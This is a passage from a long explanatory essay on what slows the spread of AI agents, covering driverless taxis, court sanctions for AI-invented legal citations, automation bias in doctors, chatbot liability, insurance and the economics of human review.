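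Driverless taxi services take longer still to expand. If each taxi gives 25 rides a day, half a million rides a week require nearly 2,900 cars. Better software can reach those cars overnight, but to double the number of rides, a company has to build or buy as many cars again and add chargers, depots and cleaners. It also needs permission wherever it wants to operate.

Among driverless cars that run the same software, a fault spreads as fast as an improvement. Thousands of them may misread the same road closure, whereas one human driver's misreading is little evidence that the next driver will make the same mistake. This is a good reason for officials to approve such cars one area at a time and to suspend them everywhere at once.

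In practice, companies mix these approaches. A Waymo car can't drive off if a passenger leaves a door open. In early 2026, Waymo was testing a system in Atlanta that offered a nearby DoorDash courier about $11 to close it. A robotic door would also work, but every car would need one, whereas couriers were already in the area and only a few doors needed closing on any day. Paying people to fill gaps like this can work for years, and it makes building a machine that needs no help less urgent.

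### Hands and judgement

The courier in Atlanta is needed to shut the taxi's open door but has almost nothing to decide. A courier who thinks the street has too many driverless taxis can act on that only by declining the job, and another courier will probably take it.

Andon Market's employees also did physical work for an AI, but they could see that customers wanted price tags and could act on it. They knew the shop's goals, had some freedom in how they worked, and would have taken Luna days or weeks to replace. A person who does one errand for an unknown client has none of these advantages. Both count equally in a tally of jobs that software hasn't taken, so that tally is a poor measure of how much influence people still have.

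Even couriers can quit, which gives them some leverage if enough of them do it together. If every courier in Atlanta refused to close the doors of its cars, Waymo would have to pay more, send its own staff or redesign the car. Dockworkers have a union to organise such a refusal, but people who find work through an app rarely know who else uses it, and the company can usually raise the offer by a few dollars until somebody accepts.

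Refusal can also protect people outside the business. A human driver can decline to go past a police roadblock, and a shop assistant can decline to sell something that looks dangerous. Someone giving orders through software may face such a refusal as long as the orders pass through people who understand them. Replacing those people with machines removes that possibility unless the makers have built in some equivalent. When AgiBot's cleaning robot left the shop in the middle of its shift, nobody could have asked it what was wrong, as they could have asked an employee who walked out.

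Companies could preserve more of this judgement while keeping the agent. Andon Labs could let the attendants set prices within a range, or let any two of them veto an order. A veto might have prevented the order for 1,000 toilet seat covers. A marketplace such as RentAHuman could require every task to state its purpose and name the person or company behind it, so that workers knew what they were helping with. Lawmakers could impose the same requirement. Workers would still need to be free to refuse a task without losing access to others. Companies could promise this, but it would be harder to check when software decides who sees the next offer.

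## Legal responsibility: lawyers who sign text written by AI

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for all of it, including any part that a chatbot wrote. Courts already had rules about signatures when chatbots began generating fake cases, and they have since applied them to hundreds of lawyers.

### What a signature certifies

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules requires a lawyer to sign every written motion and similar paper, or the person filing it to sign if they have no lawyer. Whoever files the paper certifies three main things, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry: that they aren't filing it to harass anyone or cause delay, that the law (or a serious argument for changing it) supports their legal claims, and that they have evidence for their factual claims or are likely to find it.

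Whoever signs a court filing must check its facts before signing. In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a penalty against Business Guides, a publisher of trade directories whose president had signed an application accusing a rival of copying. The publisher planted errors in its directories and thought it had found ten of them in the rival's. A judge's clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten entries contained no error. Business Guides may well have believed its accusation, but honest belief was not enough when an hour of phone calls would have disproved most of it.

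In English courts, a party or its lawyer signs a "statement of truth" on documents that set out facts, and signing one without an honest belief in those facts can be contempt of court. For legal argument, judges rely instead on the lawyer's professional duty not to mislead them. In June 2025 the High Court ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. In one of the cases before it, a solicitor had relied on 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that didn't exist. The solicitor had trusted research that the client had done partly with AI.

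### How many invented cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions about material that AI made up. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a worldwide total of about 712 cases at the end of 2025. On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026).

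The database counts decisions, so several bad filings in one lawsuit may appear as a single case, and fabrications that nobody noticed don't appear. An analysis cited in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. If that share still held in October, about 600 of the American cases involved lawyers or other professionals.

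The problem may have peaked. Keckley (2026) reported in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have become more careful, and newer models may invent less. But counts for recent quarters can also look low at first, because researchers learn of some decisions months later.

Britain has fewer known cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by a barrister, reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones. Journalists who searched published judgments found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a "tear-jerking" victim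 personal statement that would bring the highest sentence. Such a statement is supposed to tell the court, in a person's own words, what a crime did to them, so having Copilot write it would have been a problem even if every fact was right.

Judges and arbitrators have also signed decisions that cite invented law. Charlotin's database includes a Québec arbitrator's award that a court annulled in April 2026 because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In May, Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial court's order in a case where both a prosecutor and a judge had used invented citations.

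### Fourteen invented cases out of sixty

One of the heaviest penalties so far came in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark lawsuit in New York. In June 2025 the defendant's lawyer filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the case. The brief cited 60 earlier cases, and 14 of them did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Some of its quotations were also wrong.

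Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered the lawyer to explain. His reply mentioned Ray Bradbury and the scribes of ancient Ashurbanipal, and blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms", according to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation*. It contained another false citation, and the judge concluded that AI had probably written the reply too. Days before the hearing, the lawyer submitted a third document with another invented case.

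That August, the lawyer testified that he found cases through an internet search and then used AI to review the brief three times. He never checked the citations himself.

Failla had raised the matter on her own initiative, so she could impose a penalty only for bad faith, not for carelessness. She found bad faith because the lawyer had either known that the citations were false or deliberately avoided finding out. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

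Failla faulted him for not reading the cases, which an appeals court had said in 2024 that lawyers must do. She had no objection to lawyers using AI for research and writing. The court could enforce the duty to read only after he had filed the brief, and it took eight months and two more bad filings to reach the default judgment. Much of the harm fell on the client, though people generally hire a lawyer so that they don't have to check the law themselves.

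### Whether checking pays

Checking only that 60 cases exist might take a lawyer two hours, or $600 of time at $300 an hour. A lawyer who cared only about money and expected a penalty of $38,877.59 would do the check if skipping it carried more than about a 1.5% risk of getting caught.

Many penalties are far smaller. In May 2026 a judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 for seven false or misrepresented quotations, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A clerk had found invented quotations in the first draft, so the lawyer told the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. With a $1,000 fine, the same $600 check saves money only if the risk of getting caught is above 60%. But lawyers also care about their reputations, and most would be ashamed to appear in Charlotin's database.

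Software can make part of the check much faster. In the analysis cited by Legal Reader, 53% of the errors were citations to cases that don't exist. A program can look those up in seconds, and Charlotin has built one. Another 20% were false quotations, which a program can also check if it has the text of the judgment. Nearly all the rest misdescribed real cases. To catch those, someone has to read and understand the case, or trust an AI model to do so.

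Specialist legal tools don't fully solve this. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools gave false answers 17 to 33% of the time, though current ones are probably better. It also describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately. A lawyer could meet much of that requirement with a citation checker. Invented cases might then become rare without lawyers reading any more than they do now, and judges would lose the easiest way to tell that nobody had read a brief.

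### Reviewers who relied on each other

Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In December 2025 a court in Illinois fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 over a brief with an invented case, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The partner had used ChatGPT to write the passage and knew that other partners would review it. They did, but the lead lawyer did not think his final review included checking the cases. The firm had about 440 lawyers, some of whom, including the partner who wrote the passage, had published warnings about unverified AI.

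A similar error occurred at the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to keep prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. The written record of the decision cited a nonexistent case three times, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). Six days later the chief prosecutor confirmed the decision. Nobody noticed the error until the boy's lawyers received the record in October. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory, but held that the mistake hadn't changed the outcome.

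In Illinois and in the boy's case, the opposing lawyers found the invented material. They had a client to defend and therefore a good reason to look up every citation. Most other kinds of sign-off have no opponent. Nobody is paid to prove a doctor wrong about a prescription they approve, or an employee wrong about a tax return.

A signature may not show that the lawyer has seen the document. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a New York case involving a company called LiveVideo, in which a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers that he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised. The papers carried his typed signature, and one still contained a chatbot's introduction to its "more coherent version of the text". The court held that a lawyer can't delegate the duties that come with a signature, and penalised him.

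Judges are sometimes more lenient with a signer who had little chance to check. In November 2026 a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of their professional duties over AI-generated citations but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the third, the local lawyer on the case, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Sparing him seems fair, but it also makes signing at the last minute less risky.

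### Doctors with wrong advice

Most of these lawyers hadn't checked the AI's text before signing it. Studies of doctors are better evidence of what happens when a qualified person does check, because researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice and count how often they follow it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got sound suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Three doctors marked the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

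The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The effect on the cases with planted errors was probably about twice as large, since the other three cases were the same for everyone. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given flawed advice got about 62% of the cases with planted errors right, compared with about 90% if they had been given sound advice.

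The wrong advice did a lot of damage, but the doctors still got most of those cases right. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never saw the errors.

The trial was small, the patients were fictitious and the model is now old. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have been better off alone. For the doctors who got flawed advice, half of the cases contained an error, far more than a useful product would produce. If errors came once in a thousand cases, reviewers might well stop looking for them. On the other hand, a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test.

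Experience helps people somewhat in catching AI errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

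### When the doctor's review made things worse

A reviewer can also reject advice that was right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with their sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

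The study's figures also show how accurate the AI was on its own. Doctors were right at first in 521 of 736 decisions, and the AI was right in all but 48 of those, or 473. Doctors were wrong at first in the other 215, and the AI was right in 171 of those. The AI was therefore right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%. Doctors who accepted its answer every time would have done about 5 percentage points better than they did by using their own judgement.

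This result is awkward for anyone who wants a person to make the final decision on safety grounds. It isn't conclusive, because the questions came from public tests that the AI may have seen in training, and they contained everything needed to answer them, whereas a patient in a clinic may have a symptom that nobody has typed in. But a reviewer can influence a decision without making it more accurate, and as AI improves, it will get harder to justify that influence by pointing to the reviewer's accuracy.

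Doctors gave up correct answers more often when they thought the AI's sources supported its wrong one. In the 48 decisions where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, a lawyer reading a confidently worded brief with 60 citations is in much the same position as these doctors.

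### What helps people notice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second randomised trial, which tested a remedy. In the trial, 72 doctors worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

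Three other AI models rated each suggestion, and their ratings set the lights. This is a sensible way to direct a busy doctor's attention, but it also makes the doctor's scrutiny of each case depend on software. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a wrong suggestion will get a green light.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. Explanations of the AI's answer can make people trust the AI more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

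Courts could require lawyers to link each citation to the exact passage they rely on, so that the signer, the opponent and the judge could each check it in a minute. At the start of a hearing, a judge could also ask the lawyer what one of the cases cited in the brief decided. This would test whether the lawyer has read the case, which a citation checker does not do.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

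Often no professional signs AI-written text. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but got no refund.

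An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem so that the company could update the chatbot. The company offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept. It then argued before a British Columbia small claims tribunal that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the adjudicator, Christopher Rivers, read Air Canada's argument as a claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

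The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot was answering customers before ChatGPT came out. None of this affected the reasoning, which would apply equally to a page of fixed text or to a current AI agent. But it took Moffatt 15 months to get the money, and many customers would have accepted the coupon instead.

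### California's ban on one defence

California has since written part of this principle into law. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody may no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow and notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

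Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian. The company can't defend itself by arguing that the robot chose its own route. It can still argue that the robot didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen what happened, or that the pedestrian was partly to blame. The pedestrian must still prove the rest of the claim, which usually means showing that the company was careless.

The main dispute could become whether a mistake was foreseeable. The more freedom an agent has, the more easily its maker can argue that nobody could have predicted a particular mistake. That argument is close to the defence that California abolished. A court could reply that mistakes of that general kind were predictable, even if the details weren't.

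The law also doesn't specify who pays when one company develops the AI, another adapts it and a third uses it. Each can blame the others. The user may be liable, especially where courts treat an agent as the user's tool, as the appeal judges did when they ruled that customers, not Perplexity, access Amazon.

### The European rules from 9 December

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law written with physical goods in mind and explicitly covers software, including AI that runs on a company's servers. Member states must put it into national law.

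The person harmed must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to show that the maker was careless. Proving this could be very hard with AI, so a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. The maker can remain liable for defects introduced by later updates, and it can't use its terms of service to avoid liability.

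The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt with the fare, or a client whose lawyer filed invented cases. Both would need other law, such as contract or negligence. The directive also doesn't treat information by itself as a product, so a court may have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is a defect in the software or merely false information, like a mistake in a book.

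These rules give the company a reason to prevent harm, but none of them requires a person to review anything. If software prevents harm more cheaply than a human reviewer, the company has a reason to replace the reviewer.

### What a mistake costs per decision

The risk of a large claim can deter a cautious founder from launching a small company at all. Suppose software makes a harmful mistake once in 100,000 decisions, and each mistake leads to a $200,000 claim. A start-up whose software makes 10,000 decisions a year has about a one in ten chance of facing at least one claim each year. If it has only $50,000 in the bank, a single claim would bankrupt it.

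A company can pay an insurer to cover that risk. The average loss is $200,000 divided by 100,000, or $2 per decision. Doctronic, which says it has malpractice insurance, charged $4 for a prescription renewal before it dropped the fee. A company that charges $4 per decision has $2 left after covering the average loss. But the premium also has to cover the insurer's own costs. If 60% of premiums go to claims, the premium is about $3.33 per decision, which leaves the company 67 cents.

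With one mistake in 20,000 decisions, the average loss is $10 per decision. A $4 fee doesn't cover that, so the company has to improve the software, charge more or give up. The break-even rate, ignoring every other cost, is one mistake in 50,000.

The same calculation applies to a human reviewer. If a doctor's check costs $5 and prevents half of the mistakes, it prevents $1 in losses per decision at the lower error rate and $5 at the higher one. A company that considered only money would drop the doctor at the lower rate and have no preference at the higher one. The calculation leaves out things the doctor might notice that never become a claim, such as a patient's discomfort with a drug.

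### Why insurers are wary

An insurer first has to know the error rate. If a trial of 250 patients produces no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 83, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. To be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 50,000, the insurer would need about 150,000 cases without a serious mistake. A new product has no such record, and an update can make the old record a poor guide.

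Mistakes by the same software also tend to happen around the same time, as they can with driverless cars. An insurer covering a million decisions a year at the lower error rate would expect ten claims, or $2 million. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 1 in 1,000 for one month, the insurer would expect about 83 claims in that month, or nearly $17 million.

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion covered almost any actual or alleged use of the technology. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

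In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a chatbot was wrong 5% of the time when the insurer assessed it, and its error rate has not changed, the policy might therefore not pay out. Such an insurer could require tests, records or a human check on certain decisions, much as a fire insurer might require sprinklers, and could drop the requirement once claims were low enough.

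When insurers exclude AI, liability again becomes more like a prohibition, at least for companies that can't pay large claims themselves. A big technology firm can set aside $17 million, but a start-up probably can't. The start-up might instead have a licensed person sign each decision, hoping that person's professional insurance would pay if it didn't exclude AI too. That insurer would then have a strong interest in whether the person had read what they signed.

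## How the barriers compare and combine

Barriers overlap, so removing one may change little until the others are removed too. For example, an insurer might require a doctor's signature even where the state no longer does. This comparison starts with online shopping because an agent faces few barriers there.

| Activity or barrier | What it slows | Can a person's judgement change the outcome? | How to remove it | Who decides |
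|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (baseline) | Very little, apart from bot blocking | Yes, if the shopper picks or approves the product | Software already does the task | Shoppers, shops and agents' makers |
| Switching costs | Customers leaving and new suppliers growing | Only if the supplier fears losing customers or has to answer complaints | Software does the paperwork; a rule makes switching automatic | Customers, suppliers and regulators |
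| Occupational licences | Software taking over reserved work | Yes, if the licence holder sees the case before the decision takes effect | A government waives the rule; a company hires one licence holder for many cases | Legislators and regulators |
| Employment contracts | Dismissing people who already have the job | Mostly over pay; over the work itself if a union has bargained for that | The employer pays the firing cost or leaves vacancies empty | Employers, courts and unions |
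| Identity checks | Signing, registering and filing | Yes, if the signer reads the request and has time to refuse | A company hires someone to sign; a rule lets agents hold credentials | Governments and ID issuers |
| Physical work | Anything that needs hands or vehicles | Yes, if workers know what the work is for and are hard to replace | The agent hires people; machines do the task | Employers, workers and regulators |
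| Legal responsibility | Releasing work that nobody has checked | Yes, if the person who signs also checks | An insurer takes on the risk | Courts, legislators and insurers |

One employee can overcome several barriers at once. A doctor who approves a prescription renewal meets the licensing rule, puts an identified person's name on the decision and gives the patient somebody to sue. The company pays one salary to overcome all three barriers, and if the doctor approves hundreds of renewals a day, that salary comes to very little per patient.

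Web agents can also cause trouble by all making the same mistake. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that agents make it easier to shop around but can't know exactly what their owners want. Prices will still reflect people's wishes if no single buyer can move them and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 people each want one of two equally good kettles, sold by different sellers. Agents that err at random will send roughly 500 orders to each seller. If all 1,000 agents run a model that picks the product on the left, one seller gets every order and can raise its price, even though nobody likes its kettle better.

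### One slow step

If software does 9.5 hours of a ten-hour job a hundred times faster, that part takes just under six minutes. A person still needs half an hour for the rest, so the whole job takes about 36 minutes. That is about 17 times faster than before, and human work takes up 30 of the 36 minutes.

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when software accelerates only part of a job. If software speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole job gets faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With *p* at 0.95 and *s* at 100, that factor is 16.8. Even infinitely fast software would raise it only to 20, because people would still have to do the other 5% of the work.

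Making the software ten times faster again would raise the overall speedup from about 17 times to just under 20 times. Cutting human approval from 30 minutes to 15 would raise it to 29 times. A company that has automated nearly everything else therefore gains most by shortening the approval step.

These figures leave out waiting. If the reviewer has a two-day backlog, the customer waits two days for 36 minutes of work.

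### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than they did in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this into a model of growth. Its central assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so extra output of one task is a poor replacement for missing output of another. If the elasticity is one half and there are two tasks, total output is 1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the amounts of each task. With 10 units of each, the economy produces 5. Raising one task to 1,000 units increases output to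 9.9, and an unlimited amount of it would increase output only to 10.

In this model, most of the gain from automation comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates, about 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

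They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating and incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Nobody should take infinite incomes literally, but even this extreme case takes more than three decades.

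The numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti measured which tasks businesses automated each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they call heroic. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that Jones and Tonetti assume too late a date for automation, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to the same point, with economists treating weak links as serious constraints while AI researchers and executives expect large effects within decades or even years.

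Whether people keep a role depends largely on whether any weak link is permanent. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical tasks that are essential to the economy. If computing power is limited, people can keep these tasks simply because automating them costs too much. If it is unlimited, people keep a role only if at least one essential physical task is infinitely expensive to automate. That condition is demanding, and robots can already serve coffee in a shop for a day, though not very well.

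Progress in software may also help other sectors less than expected. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which automation takes longer to reach the wider economy when what machines learn from coding carries over only weakly to other work. In some versions of the model, stronger learning within the software sector delays automation elsewhere.

Licence and signature requirements can also be weak links, but lawmakers can remove them much faster than engineers can build a good robotic hand. So a forecast based on how hard tasks are to automate could be roughly right about plumbing but badly wrong about prescriptions, where the barrier is a legal requirement.

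### Less attention for each decision

People who do the tasks that machines can't may gain bargaining power. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Their job includes many tasks besides reading scans, so automating some of it makes the rest more valuable. Jones contrasts them with Uber drivers, whose pay is likely to fall because a driverless car does the whole job.

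But each person at a weak link may also have to handle far more cases. Someone who does the ten-hour job alone finishes four cases in a 40-hour week. If automation leaves half an hour of human work in each case, the same person can finish 80. If the company wants 800 a week without hiring anyone, that person has three minutes for each.

Catalini and colleagues argue that the need to check work limits the AI economy, because checking still takes human time and experience even as computing makes the work ever cheaper to produce. They also expect the number of capable checkers to shrink. Companies that automate entry-level work stop training future experts, and existing experts help train their own replacements by writing down what they know.

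Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI to check another would create false confidence because the two share blind spots. A company that releases unchecked work keeps the profit and passes much of the risk to everyone else.

This is a theory, and nobody knows the size or speed of the checking problem. The decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations is consistent with the part about training, though it may have other causes. The trials that gave doctors flawed advice suggest that spending less time on each case could be harmful, since the doctors missed errors even with over ten minutes per case.

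Well-chosen rules, such as limits on what an agent may sign, can make up for some of the lost time. But whoever writes a rule has to foresee the cases it will cover, whereas a reviewer can notice something nobody foresaw.

### Which industries have the strongest barriers

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, rates how exposed seven American industries are to AI agents. All seven make money partly because customers find it hard to search, compare and switch. Chen estimates what share of each industry's profit margin comes from this friction, then considers how well switching costs and regulation protect it. Low exposure means strong barriers:

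| Industry | Share of margin from friction | Switching costs | Regulatory barrier | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services | 30–50% | Moderate | High | Low to moderate |
| Insurance brokerage | 40–50% | Moderate | High | Low to moderate |
| Financial advice | 30–50% | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Card payments | 40–60% | High | High | Moderate |
| Management consulting | 50–70% | Low | Low | High |
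| Travel booking | 60–80% | Low | Low | High |
| Business software sold per user | 60–80% | Moderate | Low | High |

Chen expects agents to leave some friction in place because of regulation, trust, long contracts and physical distribution. A broker who earns $100 on a sale, $40 for real work and $60 from friction, would earn $55 if these barriers protected a quarter of the $60.

The ratings depend heavily on Chen's judgement. Legal services and financial advice have identical entries in the three middle columns, yet Chen rates financial advice as more exposed. Insurance brokerage gets more of its margin from friction than financial advice does, at least at the low end of the range, but Chen rates it as less exposed. Chen must have considered something else as well, and another economist could reasonably have ranked these industries differently.

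The broad split between industries is easier to defend. Those with high regulatory barriers all have moderate exposure at most, while those with low barriers are all highly exposed. Switching costs make less difference, so the ranking will last only as long as the regulation does. Regulation can change quickly. Utah signed an agreement waiving a rule on prescribing less than two years after it created its regulatory sandbox.

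Chen's ratings also concern profits, which can hold up while people lose their jobs or their influence. A law firm protected by its licence could keep its fees while having one partner sign documents that twenty lawyers used to write. Chen chose these industries to test how bad an AI shock could be, so the ranking leaves out construction and childcare, where Chen expects AI to help workers more than replace them in the near term.

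### Slow institutions and competitive pressure

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to slow AI down and keep control mostly with people and organisations. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Because each takes its own time, they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect controlling AI to make up more and more of people's work.

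A good deal of evidence suggests that AI is spreading slowly. In early 2026, according to Deccan Herald's *AI adoption*, 80% of firms in a large survey reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AI's spread "surprisingly slow". Gallup reported in November that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

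Predictions of rapid change have also done badly. In an interview with Narayanan, the host of Persuasion (2026) recalled that in 2017 someone who is now famous in Silicon Valley pointed to a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) discusses a more careful forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo. His 2021 predictions about what AI would be able to do over the next few years were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong.

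Kulveit and colleagues, like others who expect competition to wear down the barriers, start from the choices of individual firms. Suppose two clinics each charge $20 for a renewal and spend $5 of it on a doctor's check. If one drops the check and charges $16, it makes a dollar more per patient and takes customers from the other, unless patients notice that the check is gone. The second clinic must then drop its check too or find patients who will pay extra for a doctor.

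Chen models a wider version of this pressure. Firms that replace workers reduce what those workers can spend, so other firms earn less and automate faster to protect their profits. Chen calls the model a stress test, not a forecast. In the middle case of 2,000 simulations, new kinds of work absorbed the workers AI displaced, but about 14% of the simulations produced a severe fall in demand.

Governments also compete. The European Commission said in April 2025 that it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI, and American states are copying one another's bills to license medical software. A government that fears losing an industry has a reason to relax its rules. It may still resist, as Illinois did with therapy and as Chinese courts did with dismissals, even though China wants to lead in AI.

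Narayanan and Kapoor answer that races to deploy AI happen within particular sectors, where regulators can deal with them. Reckless companies can also lose out to competitors. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. General Motors gave up on the taxis the following year, and Waymo, a competitor, now carries passengers in the city.

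Cruise is a strong example of competition protecting human review, but the harm was unusually easy to see. Everyone knew which car had hit the pedestrian, and a regulator could take away the permit. If a clinic drops a doctor's check and one patient in 10,000 stays on the wrong tablets for a year, the patients and the regulator may never connect the harm to the missing check. Competition probably protects human review best where mistakes are easy to see and trace.

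Slow adoption on average can also hide fast adoption by a few companies. A start-up has no staff to dismiss and no old procedures to change. If it takes customers from older firms, the barriers inside those firms stop mattering, but a survey will still show slow adoption because it counts the many firms that haven't changed. The available surveys don't show how often this happens.

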